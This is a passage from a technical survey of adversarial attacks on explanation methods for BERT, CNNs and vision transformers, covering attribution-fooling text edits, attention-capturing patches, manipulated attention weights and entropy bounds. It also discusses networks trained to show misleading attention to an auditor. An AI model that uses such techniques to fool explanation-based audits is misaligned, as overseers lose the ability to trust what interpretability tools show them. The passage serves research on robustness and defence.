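They attacked each of BERT's attention heads separately, replacing at most a fifth of the words. Heads in the same layer were about equally robust, but later layers were more fragile than earlier ones. They leave the reason open, but a plausible one is that the first layer computes its attention weights only from the words and their positions, so a new word directly affects only the scores that involve it. By the last layers, every vector contains some information from the replaced word, so all the scores can change. If so,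 the common practice of using the last layer's attention as the explanation relies on the part of the model that is easiest to disturb.

Edits computed against one model and attribution method can also work against others. When Ivankay and colleagues tested this with about a tenth of the words replaced, some of the transferred edits lowered the correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random replacements did, though they were much less effective than a direct attack. An attacker can also prepare replacements in advance and use them without querying a model. Ivankay and colleagues used half of the test data to compile lists of the most frequent successful replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie". Applying these lists to the other half still reduced the correlations. A list that works across architectures must exploit something they have in common. This may simply be that the new words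 are unusual, since an unusual word is likely to get an unusual score on any network.

### Dividing by how visible the edit is

A comparison that counts replaced words treats a deft edit and a clumsy one alike. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide the change in the attribution by the size of the change in the text. For a text $s$ and an altered text $\tilde s$ in its neighbourhood $N(s)$ with the same predicted class, they define

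$$k(s)=\max_{\tilde s\in N(s)}\frac{d\left(A(\tilde s),A(s)\right)}{d_s(\tilde s,s)}$$

where $A$ is the attribution and $d$ the correlation distance from before. The average of $k$ over a dataset is the fragility of an attribution method on a given model: a high value means that edits which are hard to notice move the explanation a long way.

$d_s$ is hard to choose because counting changed letters doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Ivankay and colleagues use two text distances. One compares the two texts' sentence vectors from a pretrained encoder, and the other is the relative increase in perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a language model (here GPT-2). They also count new grammatical errors with an automatic checker.

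Along with the measure, they introduce a new attack that takes its replacement words from a language model. It masks the chosen words and uses the model's top 15 predictions for each gap, which fit the context better than words from a fixed list. For example, the new attack changes "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key", while TextExplanationFooler changes it to "newspaper the delete key". On a longer text about Intel chips, the two attacks disturb the attribution almost equally, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.28. But the new attack keeps the text closer to the original, with a similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.91, so $k$ is 20 for the new attack and 4 for TextExplanationFooler.

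For most combinations of model, attribution and dataset, the new attack raised the overall estimate of $k$ by 30 to 50 per cent when distance was measured with sentence encoders, and by 50 to 150 per cent when it was measured with perplexity. The larger gain is less impressive because words that one language model suggests tend to look likely to another. The ratio is also unstable for the best edits. Raising the similarity between two texts from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the denominator and doubles $k$, but a 0.01 difference in similarity is well within the error of any sentence encoder.

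Ivankay and colleagues applied this measure to the same six architectures, in 16 pairings of model and attribution method per dataset, but used it to show that one attack beats another. For comparing architectures, it has a clear advantage over counting words, because a network whose attributions change only when the input contains nonsense like "newspaper the delete key" would score as more robust.

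### The angle between two heatmaps

For images, Mehrpanah and colleagues scale each attribution map to unit length before comparing it with another. With $e(x)$ for the map and $l(x)$ for the logarithms of the class probabilities, their sensitivity measure is

$$\mathcal R=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left\|\frac{e(x)}{\|e(x)\|}-\frac{e(x+\delta)}{\|e(x+\delta)\|}\right\|-\gamma\,\|l(x)-l(x+\delta)\|$$

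Two unit vectors at an angle $\alpha$ are $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ apart, so without the second term the measure ranges from 0 to 2 and corresponds to an angle. If a map gets brighter by the same factor everywhere, the angle is zero, which is reasonable because software usually rescales heatmaps before displaying them. The second term penalises changes in the prediction, but with $\gamma=0.0001$ it hardly restrains the attacker, and nothing else in the formula forces the predicted class to stay the same.

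They computed attributions for the log-probability of the class, not its raw score. Log-softmax is curved even where the network's raw scores are linear, so the attacker gets useful second derivatives from a ReLU network without replacing ReLU with softplus.

On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, gradient maps had an average sensitivity of 0.61 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 0.11 for ViT-B/16, the standard mid-sized vision transformer. Ignoring the penalty, these values equal about 35 and 6 degrees.

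Several things weaken this apparently strong support for the sturdiness view. The spread is very large for the ResNet, with a standard deviation of 0.54 over 500 images. One standard deviation either side of the mean covers angles from about 4 to 70 degrees, so some of its maps hardly changed while others became unrecognisable. The ResNet was also more accurate, classifying 77 per cent of the validation images correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the transformer. Both figures are low for ten classes because Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the networks from scratch on a small dataset, whereas in practice people nearly always start from a pretrained transformer.

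Training may matter more than architecture here. Merely raising the learning rate brought the ResNet-50 down to 0.10, level with the untreated transformer.

The transformer in this comparison used ReLU instead of the usual GELU, to keep the activation function the same across training methods. This makes it an unusual ViT, but it helps test the argument that transformers are steadier because GELU is smooth. If a transformer with ReLU was already steadier than a ResNet with ReLU, GELU's smoothness cannot explain the difference.

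Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the experiment with five more attribution methods and, using smaller networks, on two more datasets, STL10 (96 by 96 pixel images) and CIFAR-10 (32 by 32). One of the methods, guided backpropagation, is a gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The table gives the average sensitivity without any special training.

| Dataset and network | Gradient map | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT | Guided backpropagation |
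|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| STL10, ResNet-34 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| STL10, ViT-Tiny | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

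On STL10 the order reverses, with the transformer's gradient maps turning by about 40 degrees and the ResNet's by about 16. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training data, which keeps vision transformers from converging reliably. On CIFAR-10 the two networks are nearly level. On Imagenette the gap is large for the plain gradient map, but it almost disappears for gradient × input, and the ResNet is steadier for guided backpropagation.

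These numbers may also not represent the worst case. The attack took only ten steps, while Ghorbani and colleagues used 300. Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured the average effect of random perturbations, and on the ResNet-50 it exceeded the attack's effect for some methods (0.25 against 0.12 for gradient × input, and 0.20 against 0.10 for integrated gradients). An average cannot exceed the maximum over changes of the same size, so either the random changes were larger or the attack stopped well short of the worst change.

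### A one-step attack on pretrained networks

The attack in *eXIAA* points the other way. It needs no gradients and no knowledge of the weights, only the model's predictions and explanations. Suppose the image shows a dog, and the classifier's second choice is "cat". The attacker finds the image that the classifier most confidently calls a cat, asks for its explanation, and picks out the pixels with the highest positive scores. These pixels are then blended faintly into the dog picture. For each selected pixel value,

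$$\hat x=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\bar x$$

where $x$ comes from the original, $\bar x$ from the cat picture, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.03 and 0.15. All other pixels stay as they were. The whole attack takes a single step.

The targets were a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet. The baseline was Gaussian noise. The measure of success is the sum of absolute changes in the explanation divided by the sum of its original absolute values. The next table shows the result with $\alpha=0.06$ and the top 10 per cent of positive scores. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT attributions over many baseline images.

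| Attribution | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 61% | 52% | 75% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 54% | 62% | 25% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% | 50% | 109% | 56% |

The attack changed the transformer's explanations more than the ResNet's for all three methods, while confidence in the predicted class changed by less than three percentage points on either network. The transformer's explanations also changed more at most other settings. The exceptions were at the faintest blends, where the integrated gradients explanations changed slightly more on the ResNet with $\alpha=0.03$.

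*eXIAA* concludes that transformers are more vulnerable to this attack, although their predictions are steadier. On the ResNet, the attack had only slightly more effect than Gaussian noise, and it had less effect than noise for DeepLIFT SHAP with only 1 per cent of the scores. On the transformer, the attack had roughly twice the effect of noise. The transformer's gradient maps and integrated gradients were therefore less sensitive to noise than the ResNet's, but more sensitive to fragments of another object.

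This result for noise agrees with that of Mehrpanah and colleagues, who found average sensitivities of 0.23 for the ResNet-50's gradient maps and 0.05 for the ViT-B/16's under random perturbations. The two experiments disagree only about deliberate attacks, which they tested in nearly every respect differently. *eXIAA* uses pretrained networks, a much smaller ResNet and a perturbation with recognisable content, such as traces of a cat, which an explanation may be right to reflect. Its measure also counts changes in the strength of the scores. If every score in an explanation doubles, the change is 100 per cent by *eXIAA*'s measure and zero degrees by that of Mehrpanah and colleagues, so a result of 109 per cent does not show how different the two heatmaps would look.

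### Medical images

The comparison covering the most networks is *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues. They attacked four convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and four transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT) on photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. All eight started from ImageNet weights, and their accuracies on each dataset were within three percentage points of each other. These similarities remove two of the objections to the Imagenette result.

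The attack is similar to the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues. It runs for 100 steps and changes each pixel by at most 2/255 of the full range. Repetto and colleagues ran it on 100 images for each explanation method. One of their measures is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps and equals 1 when they are identical.

Unfortunately, no explanation method ran on both groups. Eight of the ten ran on the convolutional networks, and the other two, AttnLRP and LibraGrad, ran on the transformers. AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation for attention layers, and LibraGrad modifies a transformer's backward pass so that gradient methods work better. The table shows the average SSIM over the four networks in each group, for both transformer methods and three of the convolutional ones. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps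 of many noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM.

| Attribution | Networks | Skin | Retina | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | convolutional | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | convolutional | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM++ | convolutional | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| AttnLRP | transformers | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| LibraGrad | transformers | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

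AttnLRP's maps on transformers are far sturdier than plain gradient maps on convolutional networks, but the difference could come from the method as well as the network. Repetto and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison, because they combined LibraGrad with Grad-CAM++ on the transformers and used Grad-CAM++ on the convolutional networks. The average similarity over the three datasets is 0.44 for the transformers and 0.43 for the convolutional networks. Their second measure, which smooths both maps and compares where the importance lies, gives 0.62 and 0.61. The two architectures therefore differ very little when the method is roughly constant, while the choice of method can more than double the similarity on the same networks.

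Baniecki and Biecek suspected that the weakness of relevance propagation would carry over to transformers. The AttnLRP scores only partly support this. The SSIM of MedViT's X-ray explanations fell to 0.53, but the plain ViT's retinal explanations hardly changed.

That near-perfect score may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the explanations. Repetto and colleagues also tested natural disturbances on the skin images, including speckle, a grainy noise that scanners produce. The average SSIM of AttnLRP was 0.59 under speckle, compared with 0.82 under attack. For SmoothGrad on the convolutional networks, it was 0.70 under speckle and 0.73 under attack. Speckle also lowered the accuracy of all the networks, so it is a larger disturbance than the attack and should change the maps somewhat more. But AttnLRP maps can evidently change a lot, and a better search might find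 smaller disturbances that change them just as much.

### Differences among transformers

The four medical transformers differed widely in the stability of their AttnLRP maps. MedViT, which mixes convolutions with attention, had the least stable maps on all three datasets, and the plain ViT had the most stable ones. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, found much larger differences in stability among a convolutional network and several vision transformers. It measured how much attributions change under input noise, without an attacker.

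Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, and higher scores mean less stable explanations. On Swin-B, a transformer whose attention stays within small windows of the image, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as ordinary Grad-CAM, so its instability on ViT-B/16 does not extend to all transformers. VarGrad, which scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, was unstable on Swin-B, scoring 73.5 there and 0.86 on PVT-v2, another transformer. These scores are averages from a single run, and a few images with extreme values dominate them.

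*Does Explainability Transfer?* hypothesizes that the Swin result comes from the hard borders between the model's windows. Noise may push the information in a token across a border, making the token's gradient jump. If so, the cause is how Swin divides up the image, and a ViT would not share it because each of its patches can attend to every other.

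## Attention weights as explanations

An attention map consists of weights the model used to produce its output, so it looks like a more direct explanation than a gradient map. But researchers have argued since 2019 over whether it explains anything. The dispute matters for attacks because an attacker may be able to change the map without changing the prediction if very different weights lead to the same output.

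### Changing the weights directly

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer classifies the result. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. To test this, they froze trained networks and replaced only the attention weights. In one test they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In another they searched for the weights furthest from the originals that moved the class probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

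In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlights "waste". The search found weights that highlight "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, still clearly negative. Shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably indicate the diagnosis, so moving attention off them changes the prediction.

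"Attention is not Explanation" suggests that the recurrent layer may cause the problem. Each word's vector can contain information from the whole text, so a network that attends to the vector at "was" may still be using the word "waste". Replacing the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately raised the rank correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews from 0.37 to about 0.65.

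In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights instead of replacing them. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and did the same with a randomly chosen weight for comparison. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing the random one. But for 84 to 90 per cent of the texts in each of four datasets, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though the layer typically assigned weights to ten sentences or fewer.

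Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one at a time, starting with the largest, until the prediction changed. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between words, removing the weights in order of their gradients instead took fewer steps for more than half of the texts. This supports methods that combine attention with gradients, such as that of Chefer and colleagues.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections to Jain and Wallace's search. First, a network computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights for each text separately, so they did not show that any real network would produce them. Second, they argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, and a classifier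 that reduces them to one number can reach the same number in many ways.

They also checked whether the classifiers needed attention. On news articles, a network with uniform attention weights had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for one with learned weights. They dropped the news datasets because attention weights cannot explain what a network does if the network does not need them.

For the remaining datasets they trained a second network $a$ to imitate the predictions $\hat y_b$ of the original network $b$ while moving its attention $\alpha_a$ away from the original attention $\alpha_b$:

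$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, KL measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This is a model manipulation. On film reviews, the second network matched the original's accuracy, and its class probabilities differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter could not move the attention as far from the original as Jain and Wallace had without changing the predictions more.

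Their last test favours the original weights. They gave each set of weights to a simpler network that looks at every word in isolation and cannot choose its own. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with those of the manipulated network. The original weights therefore contain real information about which words matter. Unfortunately, this does not help an auditor who sees only one network, because a manipulated network predicts just as well as an honest one. (Pruthi and colleagues' deceptive attention shows that this also holds for BERT.)

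Later experiments show that the result depends on the task and the training. *Attention is not Explanation* covers classification, question answering and inference between sentences, but *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce different attention on the last two. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that an imitator had to give up more of the original model's predictions when that model had also learned to fill in masked words. In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) perturbed the attention scores of recurrent networks during training, which brought the weights closer to gradient-based importance. They left transformers to future work.

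### The same tests on transformers

Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all drew their conclusions from models with one or two attention layers on top of a recurrent, convolutional or simpler network. None tested a transformer.

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) explains why the task matters when attention weights are used as explanations. In the recurrent text classifiers studied, a word's score depends only on that word's own vector and on parameters that stay the same for every text. The attention layer acts as a set of gates that let some words through more than others, and the classifier can manage without it. When a network answers a question about a text, the scores also depend on the question. Shuffling the attention weights of recurrent networks reduced accuracy by 5 percentage points on film reviews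 (from 91 per cent), 41 points on inference between sentences (from 76 per cent) and 68 points on the simplest question-answering task (from 96 per cent).

In a transformer, every attention score depends on two tokens, so the account of attention as a gate does not apply even to classification. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of BERT and of a translation transformer in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, so transformers evidently depend on their attention weights. But a random shuffle is a much weaker test than a search for the best alternative weights. Shuffling several layers also gives the later ones vectors unlike any in training, which could ruin the output whether or not the weights explain it.

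Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used linear algebra in *On Identifiability in Transformers* to show that different attention weights can give the same output. In BERT, the value vectors that a head averages have 64 numbers each, so they span at most 64 dimensions. If the text has more than 64 tokens, some vectors are linear combinations of others, and weight can shift between them without changing the sum.

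For example, suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3 and the attention weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The output is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.9. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their sum nor the output. The weights could therefore be (0.1, 0.9, 0) or (0.55, 0, 0.45), and the middle token's weight could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

With attention heads of size 64, as in BERT, the weights over a text of $n$ tokens can move in at least $n-65$ independent directions while still adding up to one and giving exactly the same output. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so at least a small step is always possible. A BERT input of 512 tokens has at least 447 such directions, and an image of 197 tokens has at least 132 in a vision transformer with heads of the same size. The alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace only keep the output within a tolerance.

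How far the weights can move depends on how peaked they are. With weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the same three values, the first weight can vary only between 0.97 and 0.985.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention that has no effect on the output, and call the rest effective attention. Effective attention equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the two become less correlated as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks at the token that separates sentences, but effective attention does not. Someone reading the raw attention map would therefore overestimate the separator's importance.

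### The entropy bound

An attacker who can change only the input has less freedom than these experimenters, because the altered input must produce the new weights through the layer's own queries and keys. Mehrpanah and colleagues derived a limit for this attacker in 2026. They start from the lowest entropy that an attention layer can reach, $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$, and measure the layer's sensitivity by the largest possible change in its attention $A$:

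$$R(A)=\max_{A'}\|A'-A\|_2\quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{Ent}(A')\geq \mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$$

The proof uses the fact that attention weights are non-negative and add up to one, so each row has an entropy between zero and $\log n$. Raising $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ removes the most peaked maps from the set the attacker can choose from and adds none. The largest distance within this smaller set cannot be greater than before, so the limit on the attacker cannot loosen. When $\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}$ reaches $\log n$, only uniform attention remains and the attacker cannot change the map.

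With three tokens, the highest possible entropy is $\log 3$, or 1.10 nats, using natural logarithms. In the table, an attacker swaps the top two weights of a peaked row and of a nearly uniform one. The last column gives the greatest distance to any row with at least the same entropy.

| Original weights | Entropy | After the swap | Distance moved | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.11 | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 1.37 | 1.38 |
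| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.09 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The swap moves the peaked row almost ten times as far. A layer whose entropy never drops below 1.09 also cannot produce the alternative weights (0.1, 0.9, 0) from the earlier example, because their entropy is only 0.33. Someone who overwrites the weights can still use that alternative, but someone who alters the input cannot.

The result is an upper limit because it assumes that the attacker can reach every map with enough entropy. A small change to an image may reach only a few of them, so a layer that can produce peaked attention might still be stable in practice.

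### Why the learning rate has opposite effects

Mehrpanah and colleagues use the bound to explain why a high learning rate can make a transformer's gradient maps more stable and its attention maps less stable. The learning rate $\eta$ is the step size of training. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, every step overshoots by more than the last, so training with large steps can settle only where the loss is fairly flat. For a network, the corresponding limit applies to the total curvature over all its parameters. Mehrpanah and colleagues raised the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 for the ResNet-50, which lowers the limit from 400 to 4.

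This is flatness with respect to the weights, but a gradient map depends on flatness with respect to the input. The two are connected because the first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a small change to the input has the same effect as some change to the weights. If the output hardly reacts to changes in the weights, it cannot react strongly to changes in the input either. Mehrpanah and colleagues use this to prove that higher rates lead to lower input curvature on average, provided training is close to convergence and a certain ratio of signal to sensitivity does not fall as the rate rises.

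Attention maps depend on the size of the query and key weights. Larger weights produce larger differences between scores, and softmax turns these into more peaked attention. Mehrpanah and colleagues take the exact relation from Zhai and colleagues (2023):

$$\mathrm{Ent}_{\min}=\Omega\!\left(n\,\sigma\,e^{-\sigma\sigma_x}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of the product of the query and key weight matrices (the largest factor by which this product can stretch a vector), $\sigma_x$ measures the size of the layer's inputs, and $\Omega$ means "at least on the order of". The exponential dominates, so with $\sigma_x=1$, doubling $\sigma$ from 5 to 10 makes the expression about 74 times smaller. In the experiments, $\sigma$ grew with the learning rate, so a higher rate gave the attacker more freedom.

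On Imagenette, a higher learning rate lowered the sensitivity of ViT-B/16's gradient maps from 0.11 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 2 that measures the angle between two maps. But it raised the sensitivity of attention rollout from 0.12 to 0.35, or from about 7 degrees to 20, while average attention entropy fell from 5.26 to 5.03 nats. (The classifier on top used a rate ten times lower, because a single high rate made training unstable.) Penalising input gradients during training, a remedy designed for gradient maps, also raised the sensitivity of rollout, to 0.30.

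The maximum entropy in this network is 5.27 nats, so its attention was almost uniform before the change. Its attention maps were steady mainly because they contained little information. Users of explanations normally want maps that single out a few regions, and by this argument those maps can change the most.

The results on CIFAR-10 fit the theory less well. The higher rate lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's attention from 0.91 to 0.00, although the theory suggests it should rise. Rollout became slightly less stable, as expected, but the average over all layers became more stable. Average entropy was within 0.0001 nats of its maximum at both rates. The original sensitivity of 0.91 means that the attack turned an almost uniform map by about 54 degrees, so attention that is even on ordinary images can still become peaked under attack. The theory concerns the lowest entropy a layer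 can reach, which the average entropy on ordinary images does not predict well.

### Attention without normalisation

If normalisation causes the trouble, removing it should help. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax of $QK^T$ with

$$\phi(Q)\,\phi(K)^T$$

where $\phi$ applies an activation function, here GELU, to every entry. In this unnormalised kernel attention the weights need not add up to one, so one weight can grow without the others shrinking. They trained ViT-B/16 on Imagenette with both kinds of attention, at an ordinary and a high learning rate, and attacked five kinds of attention map. Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed alongside rollout, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes between layers.

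| Attention map | Softmax, ordinary rate | Softmax, high rate | Kernel, ordinary rate | Kernel, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the higher rate made four of the five maps less stable and did not help the fifth. With kernel attention, it made three of them more stable, which supports the theory. But even at the high rate, kernel attention's last-layer attention and rollout were still less stable than those of the ordinary softmax network. Kernel attention also made attention multiplied by gradients extremely unstable, and the higher rate made this worse.

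The choice of activation function raises a more serious doubt. When Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU, softplus, a shifted exponential unit and cosine similarity, attention further from uniform was again less robust, as with softmax. Only GELU reversed the pattern, although softplus is a very similar function, and they leave the reason open. They conclude that removing normalisation is necessary for the benefit but not sufficient. Since only one of the five variants reversed the pattern, normalisation seems to be one obstacle among several.

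On STL10, the higher rate raised the sensitivity of kernel rollout from 0.12 to 0.61. Mehrpanah and colleagues also list practical limits: the number of tokens is fixed, the models were trained from scratch on small datasets, and a pretrained transformer cannot simply switch to kernel attention, because it learned its weights for softmax. They used kernel attention to test the theory and do not recommend it as a finished defence.

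A simpler option is to divide the scores by a larger constant before the softmax, which keeps attention closer to uniform. This makes the maps more robust, according to the entropy bound, but also blurred and uninformative. Changing a trained model this way can also reduce its accuracy.

### How quickly attention can change

The entropy bound limits how far attention can move, but an attacker also cares how large an input change is needed to move it. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. A finite constant would guarantee that small input changes have limited effects.

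Dot-product self-attention has no such constant that holds for all inputs. To see why, let each token be a single number that serves as its own query, key and value, and take the three tokens 0, $a$ and $-a$. The first token's query is zero, so it attends equally to all three and its output is zero. Now move this token to a small value $\delta$. Its scores with the other two become $\delta a$ and $-\delta a$, which tilts the weights towards $a$, and its output changes by approximately

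$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}a^2+\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\delta$$

For $a=1$ the output changes by $\delta$, and for $a=10$ by $67\delta$. The factor multiplying $\delta$ has no upper limit, because $a$ can be arbitrarily large. A convolution, by contrast, multiplies its input by fixed weights, so one constant bounds this factor for all inputs.

Real transformers usually rescale the vectors before each attention layer, which keeps them within a limited range, and several groups have calculated local Lipschitz constants for vision transformers. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues say their own theory is hard to extend to text of any length because the constant is unbounded when the input length can vary, a result they cite from Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021).

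Softmax by itself dampens small changes in the attention scores. The weights change by at most half as much as the scores, and by even less when attention is peaked. In the three-token example, the weights in the nearly uniform row change by up to 0.36 times as much as the scores, while those in the peaked row change by no more than 0.03 times as much. Swapping the top two weights in the peaked row requires moving the second score from 4.6 below the first to 4.6 above it. In the nearly uniform row, the gap between the top two scores is only 0.29.

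Peaked attention can therefore shift further, but only if the attention scores change much more. It becomes vulnerable when the query and key weights are so large that a modest change to the input changes the scores a great deal. These large weights also produce peaked attention.

### One patch that draws every query

In *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues altered a small square in an image so that almost all the other tokens attended to it. They wanted the model to misclassify the image, so this is an attack on predictions, and they did not try to hide the square. They assumed that the attacker knows all the model's weights.

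The attack exploits the way queries and keys cluster in trained vision transformers. If all the queries lie close to their average $m$, the score of a key $k$ with any of them is roughly $m\cdot k$, so moving the key in the direction of $m$ raises its score with every query. If the queries were instead spread evenly around zero, moving the key towards some would move it away from others. In an image of 197 tokens, a key gets 99 per cent of a query's attention once its score is about 10 higher than the other scores, assuming those are all equal.

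Lovisotto and colleagues identified three conditions that make this easier: large query and key weights, long vectors, and inputs whose average is far from zero. The first condition involves $\sigma$, which also appears in the entropy bound. In the first layer of a mid-sized vision transformer, $\sigma$ was 0.8 before training. After training, it was 61 in ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, which is the same size but was trained with a different recipe. Both papers thus trace the weakness to the same weights, although one studies wrong predictions and the other unstable maps.

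Standard attacks largely failed to exploit the attention weights. They follow the gradient of the classification error, and in the vision transformers that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the part that passes through the values. A standard attack therefore proceeds almost as if the attention weights were constant. Lovisotto and colleagues instead maximised the attention scores before the softmax, over many heads and layers, and so avoided the region where the softmax output hardly changes. With patches covering 0.5 per cent of the image, about the area of a single 16-by-16-pixel token, they reduced the accuracy of some ViTs on ImageNet to zero. They also reduced the average precision of DETR, an object-detection transformer, to below 3 per cent.

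The small gradients of a saturated softmax also affect measurements of explanations. An attack that follows these gradients may stop early and make an attention map look more robust than it is.

A single convolutional layer prevents this kind of capture. A 3-by-3 filter carries information from a changed pixel only to its immediate neighbours, so an altered 16-by-16 square affects only an 18-by-18 region in the next layer. The filter's weights are also fixed, so the square cannot increase its own share of the sum. Its influence still spreads layer by layer, and patches can fool convolutional networks as well.

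Two other groups published patch attacks on the attention of vision transformers at about the same time. Mehrpanah and colleagues later saw a similar collapse without any visible patch. In examples from their softmax transformer, a small perturbation of the whole image concentrated the last layer's attention on a single patch. The invisible version is more dangerous for someone who relies on attention maps, because the heatmap correctly highlights a visible patch that captures the attention.

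## Heatmaps from vision transformers and image–text models

Many heatmaps for vision transformers combine attention with gradients or relevance scores, or compare image patches with a text. Three recent attacks on such heatmaps have different aims. A-SAGE changes both the prediction and the heatmap, AdViT changes the prediction but keeps the heatmap looking normal, and X-Shift changes the heatmap but keeps the prediction. The first two also bear on the 2023 conjecture that relevance propagation would have the same weakness in transformers as in earlier models.

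### Relevance propagation as a target

Baniecki and Biecek based their conjecture on two earlier works, Heo, Joo and Moon's paper and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. In both, the attacker changes the model's weights, not the input. Dombrowski and colleagues provided separate evidence for input attacks by altering only the image to replace a convolutional network's relevance maps. The conjecture therefore covers both kinds of attack, but A-SAGE and AdViT test only attacks that alter the image.

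AttnLRP, which adapts relevance propagation to attention layers, is an obvious target because it is among the more faithful methods for transformers, and an attacker who knows the weights can differentiate its scores. However, it assigns no relevance to positional encodings, which mark each patch's place in the image. In tests on the vision transformer DeiT, *Revisiting LRP* found that a map of positional relevance alone performed about as well as the AttnLRP map. An attack on AttnLRP therefore targets only part of what relevance propagation can show.

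### A-SAGE: a wrong prediction and a new heatmap

Zheng, Li and Liu, in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, presented A-SAGE at the AAAI conference in 2026. The attack searches for an altered image that minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+0.4\,\mathcal L_{\text{attn}}+0.6\,\mathcal L_{\text{LRP}}$$

The first term pushes the image out of its correct class. It lowers the raw score of that class, its probability and its lead over the strongest competitor. The second term raises the attention entropy in every head and layer, which spreads attention evenly over the patches. (The patch attack of Lovisotto and colleagues did the opposite and drew all the attention to one place.)

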